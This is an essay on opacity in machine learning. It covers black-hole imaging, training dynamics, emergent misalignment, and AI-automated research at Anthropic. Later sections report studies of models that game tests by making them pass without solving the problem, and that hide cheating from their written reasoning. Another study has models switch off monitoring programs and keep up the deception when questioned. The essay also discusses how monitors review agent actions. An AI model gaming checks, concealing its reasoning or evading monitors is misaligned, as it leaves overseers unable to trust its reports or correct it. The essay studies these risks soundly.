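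Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

- Its training data should be varied enough to cover the physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers should keep track of biases that their own choices introduce.
- They should first test the method where they already know the answers by other means.
- Where they don't, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

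The first two conditions always apply. Adding the third is enough for monitoring a known black hole at a familiar resolution, and the fourth is for unfamiliar cases. The astronomers who made the 2019 image had already followed similar principles with algorithms that weren't machine learning. They included rings, crescents, discs and pairs of blobs in the data they used to prepare some of their programs, so that the programs wouldn't find a ring merely because everyone expected one. They also compared several imaging methods. All of them favoured a ring, but the positions of its bright spots varied with the method, so the team didn't trust the spots.

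A case from cosmology shows what can happen when the first condition fails. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on simulated galaxies to estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But when they trained it on one family of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another. Because the network is opaque, it is hard to say what it had learned that didn't transfer.

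PRIMO, a machine-learning method, produced a picture of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. It fills the gaps in the measurements with patterns from 30,720 simulated images of black holes. It isn't a deep network, and its algorithm is relatively easy to understand. Doboszewski and Elder nevertheless think against drawing conclusions from the extra detail, because it is finer than the telescope can resolve and astronomers can't check it independently.

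They also have two concerns about the simulations. The first is that no single simulation of this kind has passed all eleven observational tests for the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, and scientists can't tell which assumptions are at fault. This matters less for M87, where the simulations do better. The second is that PRIMO's developers based the mass of M87's black hole in the simulations partly on the telescope team's 2019 estimate, which came from the same 2017 data. PRIMO has done well in other tests, including one that took its training patterns from random noise instead of simulations, but its agreement with the 2019 image isn't fully independent confirmation.

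Comparing the two pictures can't show whether their makers worked independently or one borrowed from the other, because the pictures could look alike either way. Judging how strongly their agreement supports them requires knowing how PRIMO was developed. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers have little reason to insist on explainable machine learning as long as the conditions they set out are met, but those conditions require extensive knowledge of the training data, the design choices and the relations between methods.

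They also note that astronomy is a low-stakes setting, since a biased image of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone. They think criminal courts have good reasons to prefer models that people can understand from the start, because a defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision about him.

### The price of tolerating an opaque product

Someone who can see that the one-weight network triples its input doesn't need to know who trained it. But a user who can't understand how a network works has to judge it partly by its data, its tests and its developers' choices. So the more product opacity a view tolerates, the more it relies on knowledge of the process. The main exception is a system whose outputs people can check one by one, such as the asteroid classifier. Checking each output is often impractical, for example when a network makes millions of classifications or when a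 mistake would do damage before anyone noticed.

It is less clear whether people must have this knowledge themselves. Kroll assumes that "all software is designed and built by people", who can be asked for their reasons. Durán's indicators likewise refer to the competence of experts and the debates of scientific communities. But a program could compare training data with test data, run the tests and report whether two models share a source. On Durán and Formanek's account, such a report would support trust if researchers had reasons to think the program was reliable. They might get those reasons by testing the program thoroughly once, without studying every system it checks.

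People would then need to know much less about each system, but they would still need to know about the checker. If another machine could confirm that the checker was reliable, perhaps nobody would need to know anything about how the original system was made. Whether trust in the system would still be justified depends on where the chain of reliable methods may end, a question Durán and Formanek left open.

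## Is the training of deep networks already opaque?

People can judge a network by how it was made only if they know how it was made. Duede and Davey think people do know this, and that only the finished network is opaque. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that training is opaque as well, even to designers with full access to it.

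Duede and Davey use Creel's functional and structural forms of transparency. They claim that training has both "in most simple cases", since the method and its code are public, but they think a trained network generally has neither. If a network had learned to tell whether four colours are enough for a given graph, its makers might be able to say at any moment which graph it was working on, but not how it was reaching an answer.

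Stein and Raidl use the term learning opacity for a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training and of the surprising effects that occur. One of these is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Another is benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data and still does well on new data. Researchers can have the code, the data and every intermediate weight and still find such effects hard to explain, so the difficulty can't be due to a lack of access. Learning opacity is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data led to the final weights.

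### Training as a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that takes one state to the next. Stein and Raidl describe training in these terms. The state is the current value of every weight, the rule is the learning algorithm, and the training data are the environment. For a single training example, the rule is

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \,\big(\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w^{(n)}, x, y)\big)_i$$

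Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is one weight after $n$ steps, $w^{(n)}$ is the set of all weights after $n$ steps, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the right answer and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate. This is ordinary gradient descent, written to show that the slope for one weight depends on all the other weights and on the example. Stein and Raidl identify three sources of opacity in this process: the starting weights, the feedback between weights and slopes, and the data.

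They illustrate sensitivity to starting values with the logistic map, a simple model of how a population's size in one generation determines its size in the next:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

With $r = 4$, a start of 0.51 leads to 0.53049 after ten steps, and a start of 0.52 leads to 0.99577. Both figures are correct, but the example is less dramatic than it looks, because the second series runs almost exactly one step ahead of the first and had reached 0.533 after nine steps. A start of 0.511 is a better example, because it differs from 0.51 by only 0.001 and leads to 0.929 after ten steps.

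Networks seem to be less sensitive than this. Stein and Raidl say that the exact starting weights matter less than the initialisation strategy, the probability distribution from which the code draws them. Their main evidence is that two strategies, which differed only in the range of the random numbers, led to test errors up to 12 per cent apart. The figure comes from *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), in which Glorot and Bengio trained networks with five hidden layers. The error was 27.15 per cent with the usual strategy and 15.60 per cent with a new one.

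This gap of 11.55 percentage points appeared on one dataset of artificial pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. The gap was 0.12 points for handwritten digits, and 2.98 and 2.01 points for two sets of small photographs. Stein and Raidl compare the 11.55-point gap with the 13.7 points by which the best systems in a well-known image-recognition contest improved between 2012 and 2017. This comparison makes the effect of initialisation look larger than it usually was.

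Glorot and Bengio also derived the better strategy from theory. If a layer has $n$ inputs and its weights have variance $V$, the variance of the signal passing through it is multiplied by roughly $nV$. The usual strategy made $nV$ equal to one third, so after five layers the variance would shrink to 1/243 of its original value. They therefore chose

$$V = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}$$

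where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the sizes of the layers on either side of the weights. When these are equal, $nV$ is 1 and the signal keeps its strength.

The calculation holds only at the start, because training soon breaks the assumptions behind it. In one network with four hidden layers, the top layer quickly saturated: its units reached a range where their outputs barely changed, and learning slowed. Much later it recovered by itself, which Glorot and Bengio called "the big surprise". A similar network with five layers never recovered. Glorot and Bengio concluded by acknowledging that many of their observations remained unexplained.

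Stein and Raidl conclude that sensitivity to initialisation limits what the philosopher Johannes Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to see roughly what will follow from a model without doing the exact calculation, and to use this to control the outcome. Developers often can't do this, and choose their settings by trial and error.

Feedback arises because each weight's slope depends on the other weights, so changing one weight can change the slopes of the rest. Take a network whose output is its input times $v$ times $w$, with an input of 2 and a correct output of 6. If both weights are 1, the slope for $v$ is −16, and the next training step raises $v$. If $v$ is 1 but $w$ is 3, the network already fits the example, and the slope for $v$ is 0. With millions of weights, this dependence makes it very hard to derive a useful formula for their final values.

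Scientists who study climate or animal populations face a similar difficulty and turn to simulations. Machine-learning researchers can instead run the training itself and observe it. Stein and Raidl see a drawback in this, because researchers then have to generalise from experiments. They cite a 2024 paper by Herrmann and colleagues, who argue that experiments in the field often favour the result the researchers want and rely on poorly defined concepts.

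The order of the training data matters as well as their content. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with easy ones such as squares and circles and then switching to more varied ones. Its accuracy on new pictures depended on when they switched.

Stein and Raidl's most striking case comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, in which Koh and Liang (2017) flipped a model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images by altering a single training image too slightly for anyone to see. The experiment was narrow. The model told dogs from fish, and all 30 test images showed the same dog. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of a pretrained network on 1,800 images, which amounts to fitting a simple linear classifier. The altered image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less sure of it than of any other training image.

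They also searched deliberately for the most damaging alteration, retraining the model after each step. The search used influence functions, which estimate how a change to one training example would change a model's errors. The case supports Stein and Raidl's claim that people can't foresee the effect by looking at the image, but it also shows that people can calculate much of it. Because the retrained part was linear, the case is weak evidence about deep training in particular.

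Stein and Raidl limit their argument to supervised learning in feed-forward networks, where every training example comes with a right answer and information flows in one direction. They suspect it extends to other learning algorithms, but their main evidence comes from image classifiers and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

### What theory can predict

Optimisation at the edge of stability is another of Stein and Raidl's examples of learning opacity, and researchers have since explained much of it. For the one-weight network that learned to triple its input, the loss is $4(w-3)^2$, which has a curvature of 8. Each step multiplies the distance between the weight and 3 by $1 - 8\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the earlier learning rate of 0.05, the factor is 0.6. With 0.3, it is −1.4, so the weight jumps to the other side of 3 and lands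 further away each time. In general, the jumps grow once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

In deep networks, the largest curvature of the loss, known as the sharpness, tends to rise during training until it passes the threshold beyond which textbook theory implies that training should fail. Instead, the weights swing back and forth and the loss rises for a while, then the sharpness falls and the swings die down. This cycle repeats, and the loss still falls in the long run.

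Damian and colleagues found the reason in 2023. Swinging across a steep valley in the loss pushes the weights towards places where the valley is less steep. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, built on this to describe the smoothed path of the weights, which they call the central flow. When there is only one steep direction, it is

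$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(\bar{w}) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla S(\bar{w})\right]$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the smoothed position of the weights, $L$ is the loss, $S$ is the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. The first term lowers the loss as usual. The second pushes towards lower sharpness, with $\sigma^2$ just large enough to keep the sharpness from rising above $2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues ran this equation and real training side by side, from the same starting weights, on six kinds of network. The smoothed loss curves generally matched, and so did the networks' predictions.

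Cohen and colleagues also studied RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the root of a running average of its squared gradients. A student can program it in a few lines, none of which contains a term for curvature. Yet they found that RMSProp steers towards regions of low curvature, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this effect from their equation, the loss fell more slowly. People had used RMSProp for years without knowing this, although they knew exactly what each step did.

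*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to Adam, a popular method that adds momentum to RMSProp. It also improves on rod flow, an alternative that models pairs of consecutive steps and so captures changes in the size of the swings that the central flow averages out.

These theories have important limits. Cohen and colleagues assume that every step uses all the training data, but practical training uses small batches. Their theory therefore can't address the effects of data order, which Søgaard emphasises, as do Stein and Raidl. It takes so much computation that they tested it only on small networks. It is less accurate at large learning rates, and they don't know whether training is then "simply too chaotic to be captured by any flow". Most importantly for developers, it treats the loss as given, so it can describe how the weights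 move without showing what the network learns.

Scaling laws have a similar limit. Developers fit these curves to the results of smaller training runs, then use them to forecast the loss of a larger run, which helps them decide how large a network to train. But the loss is an average over many predictions, so two networks with the same loss can behave differently on a particular task.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

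A forecast of the loss can miss large changes in a model's behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it a little further on examples of insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since produced this effect, known as emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

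According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), emergent misalignment was discovered by accident. This suggests that its discoverers hadn't expected it, though it doesn't show that nobody could have. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that misalignment appeared abruptly during training in three of the six studies it compares, which makes it harder to foresee from the early part of a run.

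Li and colleagues argue that the effect is predictable. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded several models' internal activity on the narrow training data and averaged it. They then measured how far each of 822 ordinary user questions lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions that had been closer to the average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models without fine-tuning.

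The figure should be discounted somewhat. Li and colleagues grouped the questions into bins of up to 20 before computing it, and they reported the layer of the network where the correlation was strongest, though they found the pattern at many layers. For three of the four datasets, open-ended questions also tended to lie closer, which may explain part of the result. The distances predict which questions will get the worst answers once a model has become misaligned, but they don't by themselves predict whether training on insecure code will make a model misaligned.

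The same paper also contains evidence that seemingly minor details affect the outcome. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The rate of misaligned answers was on average 52.5 per cent lower in the code format.

In other respects the result is stable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning to see whether any led to less general misalignment. They found no strong case of this among runs that fitted the training data equally well. Like Li and colleagues, they could partly predict a model's scores from its internal activity before fine-tuning.

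Researchers also have trouble measuring what they want to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that results vary with the choice of judge and scoring threshold, and that two models with nearly the same rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in different ways. A method that correctly forecast the rate could therefore still miss the kind of behaviour developers most need to know about.

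### Knowing the rule and foreseeing its results

Much of the dispute is verbal. Stein and Raidl accept that anyone with the learning algorithm, settings, data and code has a complete description of how the weights will change. Duede and Davey's claim is only about how people go about training a network, and it doesn't imply that they can foresee the result. The logistic map shows how both can be right. Its rule is one line of school algebra, but hardly anyone could give its value ten steps after a start of 0.51 without calculating it.

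The two papers disagree about the word "transparent", but settling that would not change what anyone expects experiments to show. A more substantial question is whether results will always be hard to foresee. Stein and Raidl think part of this difficulty may be permanent, because removing the sensitivity and feedback would fundamentally change how networks learn. They suspect that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable algorithms from the start, might be "a pipe dream".

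This doesn't follow, because people can come to understand a system that remains just as complex as before. For $r = 4$, the logistic map has an exact solution:

$$x_n = \sin^2\!\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right)$$

The formula explains that the map is sensitive because each step doubles any error in the angle, though it doesn't make the map less sensitive. Central flows are a more realistic example. The weights still swing back and forth, but researchers can now say where their average is heading and why. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that a coarser description of training might be a promising route, and a central flow is such a description.

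They also claim that learning opacity isn't due to the limits of human cognition. Yet pragmatic understanding, the kind they say developers lack, means seeing consequences without exact calculation, and only someone who can't calculate quickly enough needs to do that. Their evidence better fits Humphreys's view that opacity is relative to a particular knower.

Developers know what their learning algorithm does at each step, and for small networks they have a good theory of how the weights move on average. But they still have no general theory of which behaviours a given dataset will produce in a large network, and emergent misalignment shows that their predictions can be wrong in important ways. Duede and Davey's claim is compatible with this, but it can easily make training seem better understood than it is.

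### The six cells for deep learning

The six-cell grid has no cell for predicting results, so the gap just described lies mostly outside it. The verdicts below apply to large deep networks in late 2026 and assume that people wrote the training code and have full access to it.

| | The making | The thing made |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | Open | Mostly opaque |
| **Structural** | Largely open | Mostly opaque |
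| **Run** | Recordable, but mostly not understood | Recordable, but mostly not understood |

At the functional level, the making of a deep network is open because the developers chose the learning algorithm, the architecture and the objective, and can state all three. RMSProp is a reason for some caution, since people who could state the algorithm didn't know an important part of how it worked. But they still knew which algorithm they were using, even though they didn't fully know its effects.

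The table's structural entry for the training process is only "largely" open because Duede and Davey's evidence comes from simple cases. A large company's training code is much longer than a student's exercise, and probably no single person there knows all of it. But somebody can usually explain each part, as with a hand-written climate model.

Developers could in principle log a whole training run, but nobody could follow the record for a large network. Researchers can use influence functions to answer some narrower questions about a run. Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a set of data on diabetic patients, so that three of the remaining four were patients who had returned to hospital. They then trained a simple model on the data to predict which patients would return, and it made many mistakes about children. The cause wasn't clear from the model's weights, because 14 of the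 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. When they used influence functions to examine a mistaken prediction, they found that each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on it as the next most influential patient.

Such estimates are less certain for deep networks. Koh and Liang's estimates correlated at 0.86 with the results of retraining, but the network they tested had only 2,616 weights. A researcher can retrain a network that small repeatedly to check the estimates, but doing so for a network with billions of weights would be extremely expensive.

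Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside networks, has made some progress on the trained network's functional cell. One technique trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Wang and colleagues used it on misaligned models and found features that resemble a malicious persona. They could change the models' behaviour by strengthening or weakening these features. Other teams found single directions in a network's internal activity that have a similar effect. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes from such work that a simple internal direction carries emergent misalignment, and that researchers can control it.

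Li and colleagues dispute that the direction is general. They extracted a direction from each of several versions of the same model, fine-tuned on different data. The directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were very similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice version made that version *more* misaligned.

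Even a direction that worked everywhere would leave the cell mostly opaque, because someone can know how to turn a behaviour up or down without knowing the algorithm that produces it.

A trained network can't be more transparent structurally than it is functionally, since nobody can know how the weights implement an algorithm without knowing the algorithm. Features and directions are the best candidates so far for the parts of a network that an explanation would mention. Li and colleagues' results suggest that researchers may have to find some of these parts again each time a model is fine-tuned on different data.

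Developers can record every intermediate number a trained network computes between an input and its output, which they can't do for a person making the same decision. When auditing the network, they can also check whether a known feature was active, and so catch a particular problem they are already looking for. But most of the computation behind an answer remains unexplained, because most of the recorded numbers belong to features that nobody has identified.

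## What AI-automated development makes newly opaque

The judgments about deep learning assumed that people wrote the training code and could explain each part of it. People no longer write most of the code at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is probably a little low because the company's records miss some of what Claude writes. Other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining code.

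Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, also estimates how much of the company's research AI does. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. About 30,000 agents (programs in which a language model acts by itself, for example by running code) were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic rated itself and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, acknowledges the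 risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

METR, an outside nonprofit in California that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate by October 2026, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the increase to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder's summary that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

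People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust, but on 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this claim on the models it expects to have, not on those it had observed. Most of this evidence comes from one company, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

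### Learning rules that people did not design

The grid's top-left cell, which includes knowledge of the learning algorithm, is open when people develop a network. Two systems that Google DeepMind described in 2025 affect that cell in opposite ways.

One concerns reinforcement learning, for which a standard rule that people designed is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

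Here $V(s)$ is the system's estimate of the reward that will follow from situation $s$, $r$ is the reward it has just received, and $s'$ is the situation it is now in. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The rule moves the old estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Anyone who knows the rule can say what each term is for.

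*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) replaced such rules with a network, called the meta-network. It trained agents to play video games. Each agent output a choice of action and several lists of numbers to which the researchers assigned no meaning. The meta-network took in a stretch of play with its rewards and produced a target for each of the agent's outputs. The agent then changed its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The researchers adjusted the meta-network's weights so that the agents it trained would earn more reward.

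They did this with many agents on 57 Atari games. The finished meta-network trained better players of those games than the best rules people had designed, and it also did better on a set of games not used in its development. Oh and colleagues could partly describe how it works. They found that the unlabelled numbers tended to jump shortly before important events, such as a large reward. Interpretability researchers can offer similarly partial descriptions of language models.

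When a large network supplies the weight updates, nobody can fully state the learning algorithm for the agents it trains. In the one-weight example, the learning rule explains why the first step raised the weight by 0.8. If a large network had produced that number, anyone could log it, but nobody could explain why it wasn't 0.6 or 1.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the other system. A person supplies a program and a way to score it. Language models suggest changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. This resembles genetic programming, except that most of the changes come from a language model instead of chance.

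AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning Google's computing jobs to machines. If $c$ is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory, the machine's score for that job is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The rule gives a score of −3 to a machine on which the job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory. It gives −5.25 to a machine on which the job would take 80 per cent of the free processor capacity and 20 per cent of the free memory. The rule therefore avoids leaving a machine with plenty of memory and hardly any processing power, a combination that few other jobs could use. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity on average. Google preferred it to a solution from deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could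 understand and debug it.

An opaque search can therefore produce a transparent rule, and the functional cell stays open as long as developers insist on readable code. Most AI-automated development meets this condition because language models mainly write ordinary code. But if networks such as Oh and colleagues' meta-network regularly outperformed the best readable rules, developers would have to accept worse results to keep the cell open.

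### Code that nobody has read

People may be able to read the code that language models write without anyone having done so. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a theory, meaning an understanding of how the program relates to the problem it solves. People who have the theory can explain why each part is as it is and see how to change the program when needs change. Naur thought they could never write all of it down.

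Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, which one group had written and another had to extend. The second group had the code, full documentation and personal advice from the first. They still proposed changes that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and that would have damaged the compiler's structure. The first group saw this immediately and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over without the first group's guidance, and their additions gradually made the original structure useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up.

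If Naur is right, an AI system may write code whose theory no human team ever holds. The engineer who requested the code might acquire a theory of it during review. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that reviews at Microsoft caught fewer defects than people expected but spread knowledge of the code through the team, and that the hardest part was understanding the change. Review is thus one of the main ways programmers come to share a theory.

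AI makes it harder for developers to know how their system works because it produces more code. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read the same share. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company, and Claude now checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. But automated review can improve the code without anyone learning how it works.

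There is some direct evidence that people learn less when they work with an AI assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things did much better than people who let it write everything. The study was small, and experienced engineers working on their own systems might lose less. Still, one Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

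Programmers have always inherited code whose authors had left, and large climate models contain a lot of it, but someone could once explain each part. With AI-written code, there may be no person who can explain a part even on the day it goes into use. Wherever this happens, the process that made the code becomes structurally opaque.

### More experiments than people can survey

In 2021 and 2022, engineers at Meta trained a language model called OPT-175B and published their logbook of over 100 pages. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The engineers also lowered the learning rate when training became unstable. These interventions helped determine the network's weights. A person can read about all the main interventions in a day, although the logbook doesn't make the training run understandable.

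Nobody could do this for the work of Anthropic's agents. Mint reports that they made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or over 370 a second. An automatic monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags some 100,000 a week for a further automatic check, after which about 50 reach a person. According to Business Today, it flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people look at roughly one in every one to two million. Because these monitors look for misbehaviour, the company would not know which of the agents' ordinary decisions had shaped the next model even if the monitors worked perfectly.

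Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps pace with its acceleration. One reason to care is that people need to know about the experiments that failed as well as those that succeeded. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 versions of a network, all of which would get 80 per cent of cases right in the long run, and scores each on a test of 1,000 cases. A single score has a standard error of

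$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the scores vary independently, the best of the thousand will be about 3.2 standard errors too high. The agent would report a network that scores 84 per cent, although it's no better than the others. A reader can correct for this only if they know how many versions the agent tried. Researchers who run experiments by hand face the same problem, but they rarely try a thousand versions.

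Anthropic's demonstration of automated research shows how much there may be to survey. In April 2026 the company gave a group of agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed every experiment. In 800 hours of combined work, the agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. To find out why, people would probably have to study what the agents tried, including much that they discarded.

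### Reasons that no person holds

The grid leaves out developers' reasons, which Kroll could recommend asking for because people design software. People can see a purpose in the terms $m/c$ and $c/m$ in AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, but they worked it out afterwards. Nobody chose those terms over, say, the squared difference between $m$ and $c$. The search kept them because they scored well.

In other cases people might be unable to work out a purpose at all. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that deep networks develop substructures that serve some of the functions concepts serve in human reasoning. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's posture, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed on a test through accidental features of the data. Boge is instead concerned with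 networks that succeed through real, general features for which no human has a concept. Such a network has only a substitute for the concept, so it probably couldn't explain the feature either.

He is writing about sciences such as structural biology, but AI research also produces large, poorly understood datasets. An agent that has processed the records of 10,000 training runs might reliably pick good settings for the next one because of a pattern nobody has described. The pattern would cause the agent's choice, but people would have no reason for it that they could evaluate.

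Developers can ask an AI system for its reasons, and they can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. But what a model reports can differ from the process that produced its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

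*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39 per cent.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it could see only its actions. The two studies don't really conflict, because a model can use a hint without working anything out, whereas cheating on a long task takes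 several steps, which the model tends to write down. Designing a training run is more like the long task, so written reasoning should be fairly informative about it. But a record of the steps may still not show why each step seemed promising.

People's accounts of their own reasons aren't reliable either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet none mentioned its position. Human reasons are useful even when people misreport them, because a colleague with similar training can judge whether a reason is good, whoever had it. People can judge an AI system's reasons in the same way if the reasons are in terms they understand, but they can't in Boge's case.

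### When the AI system is the one hiding something

Burrell listed deliberate concealment by companies and states among the sources of opacity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. Automation strengthens this motive, since a company's methods of automating research may be among its most valuable secrets. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the acceleration are unreleased, so outsiders can't study them.

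AI-automated development adds the possibility that the AI system conceals information from the company, even without planning to. Baker and colleagues tried to stop a model from cheating by penalising it whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer mentioned it.

In other experiments, models concealed their actions more actively. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models a goal and an opportunity to pursue it against their developers' wishes, for example by switching off a monitoring program. When OpenAI's o1 had acted this way, it kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of follow-up questions. The researchers designed the situations to elicit such behaviour, and the models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence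 of how often this happens in ordinary work. But developers can't rely on an AI system's own account alone to establish what it did.

Creel could set concealment aside because it doesn't affect a skilled person with full access. That is harder to do when AI agents carry out the development. A company's engineers may have access to every log and weight and still miss a flaw that an agent has put into the training code, if finding it would require reading more than they can or understanding the agent better than they do.

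### Two generations

Until now, process opacity and product opacity have had separate causes, and learning more about one has done little to reduce the other. They become connected when an opaque network develops the system.

Suppose people train a language model, A, by a method they know, then have A choose and write the training data for a new model, B. Users notice that B gives oddly cautious answers about tenants' rights. B's developers search the training data and find that A wrote most of the examples on this subject and made them cautious. To learn why, they would need to know how A turned its instructions into those examples. That is a question about how A works, so A's product opacity has become part of B's process opacity.

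| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the training data | People | A | B |
| What explains the choice | People's reasons | How A works | How B works |
| Why that explainer works as it does | People's education and experience | A's training by people | B's training on A's data |

The question about C leads back to B, and then to A. If investigators could find the real explanation for a choice nine times in ten, and their mistakes were independent, they would trace it back through two generations 81 per cent of the time and through five generations 59 per cent. The numbers are invented, but any success rate below 100 per cent would produce a decline. Conversely, if interpretability researchers worked out how A works, they would also explain a large part of how B was made.

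Opacity in the developer is not new, since nobody understands human brains either, and Peters would say that people manage to trust human developers anyway. However, there is evidence that a model can pass its own habits of thought to a network it builds without those habits showing in anything it writes down, which human developers don't do.

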